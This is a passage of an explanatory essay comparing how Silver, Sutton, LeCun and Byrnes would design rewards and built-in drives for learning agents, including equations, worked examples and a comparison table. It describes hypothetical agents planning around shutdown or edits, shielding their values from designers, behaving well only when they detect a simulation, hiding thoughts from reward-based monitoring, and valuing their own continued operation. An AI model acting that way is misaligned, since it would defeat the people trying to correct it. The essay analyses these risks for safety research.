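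Developers already deal with loopholes by watching what an agent does, switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for a while and then fail, because an agent that plans well enough will plan around being switched off or edited, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might behave well until people could no longer correct it. Silver's adjustable reward is a faster version of the same cycle, so it also assumes that the agent will let people correct it.

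Changing the reward may also fail to change what the agent wants. An agent that plans ahead usually judges its plans by learned values, and the reward updates those values only after the agent has acted. Byrnes gives the example of a person whose values lead them to refuse to try an addictive drug, although their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, in effect changing their own reward to match their values. An advanced agent might protect its values from its designers in the same way.

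Silver gave a partial answer in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would respond to people's distress by changing course, but that the problem still needs an enormous amount of research. His answer doesn't explain how to write such a goal into a reward. In 2026 Silver suggested developing the agents in simulations, where researchers could see how they treat others, including less intelligent agents, according to *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*.

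Simulations would at least make devaluation tests easy, and researchers could let an agent seize control of its own reward without harming anyone. But if an agent can tell it is in a simulation, its good behavior there is weak evidence of how it would behave outside. Silver's coauthor, Rich Sutton, also has doubts about simulations. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls any simulation of the world "microscopic" compared with the real thing.

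Byrnes concludes that every combination of signals is dangerous, but he supports this with examples and a standing challenge to propose a reward without loopholes, not a proof. A health assistant that could only send messages would also have few ways to carry out the worst examples. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve the loophole problem anyway, because an agent that cheats on its tasks isn't very useful. Byrnes agreed that ordinary fixes should work for the language models of 2025. The two sides therefore differ mainly about agents that can plan better than the people correcting them, and Silver and Sutton's paper has no specific mechanism for that case.

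### Sutton: an agent that sets its own problems

Sutton's design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), adds something between the reward and the agent's behavior. Sutton described an earlier version in 2020. In *The FOAK Cycle for Model-based Life-long Learning*, he explained that a reinforcement learning agent starts with the problem of maximizing reward and should then find new problems for itself, such as reaching subgoals.

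Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps, which the agent repeats throughout its life. For the foraging animal, they might go like this:

1. It constructs a feature, which is some property of its situation that it can recognize, such as being on a hilltop.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of getting to a hilltop.
3. It learns an option, meaning a way of behaving that lasts for many steps and then stops. Here the option is a route to the top.
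4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the route ends and how much reward it gives on the way.
5. It plans with that model, treating "go to the hilltop" as a single move.

Nobody chooses the subproblems in advance. "In no way are all possible sub-problems built in," Sutton said in a May 2026 lecture at MIT (The Tech, 2026). He considers this kind of play, which all sorts of animals do, a core part of intelligence.

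Whether these subproblems are built-in drives depends on how the agent scores them. In a paper on "reward-respecting subtasks", Sutton, Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed keeping the original reward and adding a bonus for the feature at the moment the option stops. Leaving out discounting, an option that runs from time $t$ to time $K$ gets the score

$$R_{t+1} + \cdots + R_K + v(S_K) + b\,x(S_K)$$

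where $v(S_K)$ is the estimated value of the place where it stops, $x$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $b$ is the bonus.

Suppose the hilltop has a value of 2, because the forager can see berries from there, and the bonus is 3. A short route through thorns gives a reward of $-4$, so it scores $-4 + 2 + 3 = 1$. A longer path gives $-1.4$ and scores 3.6, so the forager learns to take the longer path. If the subproblem had rewarded only getting there quickly, the forager would have learned to go through the thorns.

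The forager uses the bonus to train the option, but not to decide what to do. Its planner predicts that climbing will bring a penalty of 1.4 and then a value of 2, for a net gain of 0.6, so the forager climbs. If a frost kills the berries and the forager knows it, the value drops to 0. Climbing would then bring a net loss of 1.4, so the forager stays where it is.

So each skill pursues its subproblem as a drive, but the agent as a whole uses the subproblems as means to an end. Wayfarer, which Machado also helped design, similarly gave its skills their own reward and trained a chooser on points. Both differ from RND, where the novelty bonus shaped every choice the agent made.

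The division is less clear if the agent spends time practicing. OaK agents can learn about one option while doing something else, but some skills will need deliberate practice, which takes time and energy. If the agent practices only as much as it expects to be useful later, play remains a means to an end. If its designers set aside a fixed share of its time for play, it will keep playing after play stops being useful, much like an agent with a curiosity bonus.

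Sutton's examples from human life, such as learning to play soccer, ride a bike and speak a foreign language, fit the second case better, because many people enjoy these things without expecting any further benefit. If the main reward of an OaK agent included a value for understanding the world, as Sutton thinks human rewards probably do, curiosity would be an end in itself by design, whatever subproblems the agent had.

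### Oak Lab and learning that never stops

The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in 2026 and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

Sutton and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. An agent can therefore know the world only roughly, and has to keep adapting its knowledge to the part of the world it is in. Every agent is then bounded in the sense used in the bird experiments, and could benefit from built-in drives.

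An agent that learns continually can easily overwrite what it already knows. The lab's first research post presents NetworkIDBD, a method that gives each connection in a network its own learning speed. In the simplest kind of learner, a weight $w_i$ changes after each prediction error $\delta$ by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the input to that weight and $\alpha_i$ is its learning speed. With an error of 1 and an input of 1, a weight with a speed of 0.1 changes by 0.1, while one with a speed of 0.001 hardly changes at all. Standard training often uses one speed throughout, so it absorbs noise along with real patterns. Sutton and Javed's method learns high speeds for inputs that help with prediction and low ones for the rest. This would keep television static from damaging an agent's knowledge. It wouldn't keep the agent away from the television if the reward paid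 for prediction errors.

Continual learning would also affect what the agent values. A habit like the key collector's should fade in an OaK agent, as long as the agent kept encountering situations where the habit lowered its reward. But tests before release would reveal less about an agent that changes every day. Sutton also expects people to copy trained agents instead of training new ones from scratch, and each copy would start with the values the original had learned.

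Sutton and Javed describe their greatest ambition as a mind that keeps its own knowledge consistent without people checking it. Such a mind could correct a false belief by comparing its predictions with what happens, but no observation would show it that its main reward was the wrong one. People would have to notice the mistake and change the reward.

### LeCun: drives that learning can't change

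LeCun set out a different design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He argues that reward isn't enough, because learning by trial and error takes too many trials. His agent would learn mostly by observing the world and predicting it. It would then choose actions by imagining their results and looking for the lowest cost (a reward with the sign reversed).

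The cost has two parts:

$$C(s) = \text{IC}(s) + \text{TC}(s)$$

The intrinsic cost (IC) measures how uncomfortable the agent is in state $s$. The trainable critic (TC) learns from memory to predict how uncomfortable the agent will be later. When a robot's battery is half full, the intrinsic cost of hunger may be zero. But the critic has learned that robots in this corridor usually run out of power ten minutes later, so it adds a cost now, and the robot goes to its charger.

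LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost cover most of the built-in drives in research on animals and robots. A robot could feel something like pain when it is overloaded or overheated and something like hunger when its power is low. It could have drives to stand up, walk, be curious and visibly affect its surroundings. It could also enjoy human company and find human suffering unpleasant.

The critic has to be trainable because no designer can foresee which situations lead to trouble. LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must not be trainable, because the agent's behavior could then collapse or drift in bad directions. An agent that can change how it calculates its cost can reduce that cost by learning to output zero. Metoyer's agents lost interest in their task when a button reset all their needs, and a trainable intrinsic cost would give an agent a similar shortcut. LeCun would therefore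 protect the intrinsic cost from outside changes as well as from learning.

That protection is limited. In LeCun's design, a module called the configurator can change the weight of each drive so that the agent can concentrate on one subgoal at a time. If the configurator could reduce the weight on human suffering to zero, the drive would still exist but would have no effect. The critic can also go wrong, because it learns from the agent's past. It may treat being near a charger as good in itself, even after the charger has stopped working, until new experience corrects it.

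Byrnes objected to LeCun's plan before criticizing Silver and Sutton's. The self-protective drives are easy to program, since a robot can measure heat and battery charge. Nobody knows how to program displeasure at human suffering. A sensor can register a cry, but an agent that dislikes cries could stop hearing them by helping the person, leaving, or covering the person's mouth. A designer who could build only the easy drives would get an agent that looked after itself and had no particular concern for anyone else.

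LeCun's later experiments have developed the part that predicts the world more than the drives. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, learned from video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To move an object, the system gets a picture of the desired result, predicts the outcomes of different movements and chooses those that best match the picture. Matching the picture is its only objective, so the robot has no curiosity, hunger or fear. LeCun has since left Meta, and The Next Web reports a $1 billion investment in such world models. The systems work without built-in drives because a person supplies each goal. They would need something like the intrinsic cost to choose their own goals.

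### Byrnes: copying the drives behind kindness

Byrnes's own proposal starts from a difference between people and other learners. Suppose you see Ahmed waiting in line for ice cream. A pure reward maximizer learns that waiting leads to ice cream, and it joins the line only if it wants some. Most people also feel slightly inclined to do as Ahmed does, especially if they like him, because they find fitting in rewarding in itself. Byrnes thinks such innate social drives explain why most people who act kindly aren't just waiting for a chance to be unkind.

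Today's language models, by contrast, act kindly because much of the human writing they learned from is considerate. Byrnes accepts this as some evidence that current models are as decent as they seem. A superlearner without pre-training wouldn't have this advantage. It could observe kindness, understand it perfectly, and still treat it only as a fact about other agents.

The reward would therefore have to supply the social drives. In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025, Byrnes argues that this is hard because programmers write the reward functions of such agents in code instead of plain language. A language model can interpret the instruction "Care about people", but a program needs an exact rule for turning sensor readings into a number.

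Byrnes suspects that the human brain avoids the problem with rewards that depend on what a person is thinking, which he calls "non-behaviorist" rewards. If a household robot's reward depends on its owner's reaction, a robot that breaks a vase can avoid the penalty by hiding the pieces. A person who thought of hiding them might feel guilty at once, before anyone found out. An AI version would need a way to read the agent's plans as it made them and feed the result into its reward.

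In two posts published in November 2025, Byrnes divides the human social drives into a "sympathy reward", for other people's happiness, and an "approval reward", for being well thought of. Both have well-known failures. Someone who finds other people's suffering painful can help them, but can also avoid thinking about them or come to see them as less than human. The wish for approval makes people chase status as well as follow norms. Even a perfect copy of these drives would have loopholes, since people have been finding them for thousands of years.

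Byrnes also doesn't yet know how the brain computes these rewards, and he leaves open the possibility that no workable reward exists. An AI might direct its sympathy at the wrong targets, such as other AI systems, and do so only after it had left its test environment. If training relies on reading an agent's thoughts, penalizing bad ones may teach the agent to have them in a form that escapes detection. Byrnes has described the approach as possibly the least bad option, not a finished plan. In December 2025 he called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions, and in a February 2026 post he still argued that we should expect superintelligent AI to be ruthless.

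He continues because some people are both very capable and kind, which means some combination of drives and upbringing can produce that result. Programmers might improve on it by making the wish for status weaker than it is in people. But a few percent of people seem to lack these social drives altogether, even though evolution had far more trials than any company will have.

### Means, ends and who could correct them

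The table applies the distinction between means and ends to each design. Calling something a "means" assumes that the agent plans well enough to see what it is useful for.

| Design | Curiosity | Control and resources | Self-preservation | Who could correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver: grounded, adjustable reward | Means, unless designers add a bonus | Means, or an end by design if the reward counts profit or income | Means | The user, through feedback that changes the reward |
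| Sutton: OaK | End by design within subproblems, otherwise a means | Means, or an end by accident while outdated value estimates last | Means | Whoever sets the main reward, while further learning weakens old habits |
| LeCun: fixed intrinsic cost | End by design, if included | End by design, if the agent has a drive to affect its surroundings | End by design | The designer, before building the agent |
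| Byrnes: social drives | Probably an end by design, as in people | Means, though a wish for status could make influence an end by accident | Means, limited by concern for people | The designers, if they notice in time and the agent still wants their approval |

The table includes profit and income because Silver and Sutton list both among the signals that could serve as rewards. A company could measure them easily. But money is useful almost entirely as a means, so a reward for profit would repeat the error that Marklund and colleagues analyzed, treating a means as an end, and the agent would have no reason to stop making money when nobody needed it.

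LeCun's design has less of an advantage on self-preservation than the table might suggest. A robot needs only modest built-in drives to avoid overheating and recharge itself, and a designer can choose how strong they are. Self-preservation that arises as a means to another goal has no such limit. A health assistant with a five-year goal would value staying in operation as much as it valued everything it could still achieve in that time. LeCun's agent would have this reason to preserve itself as well as its built-in drives, because it plans ahead to minimize its cost function.

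Each way of allowing correction has a weakness. Silver's reward is easy to change, so a mistaken weight need not last, but the agent can also influence whatever changes the reward, including the user. The agent's learning can't alter LeCun's intrinsic cost, but a designer who got it wrong would have to replace that part or build another agent. In Byrnes's design, the agent might want people to correct it because it would care what they thought of it. That would be the best protection if it worked, but nobody knows how to program it.
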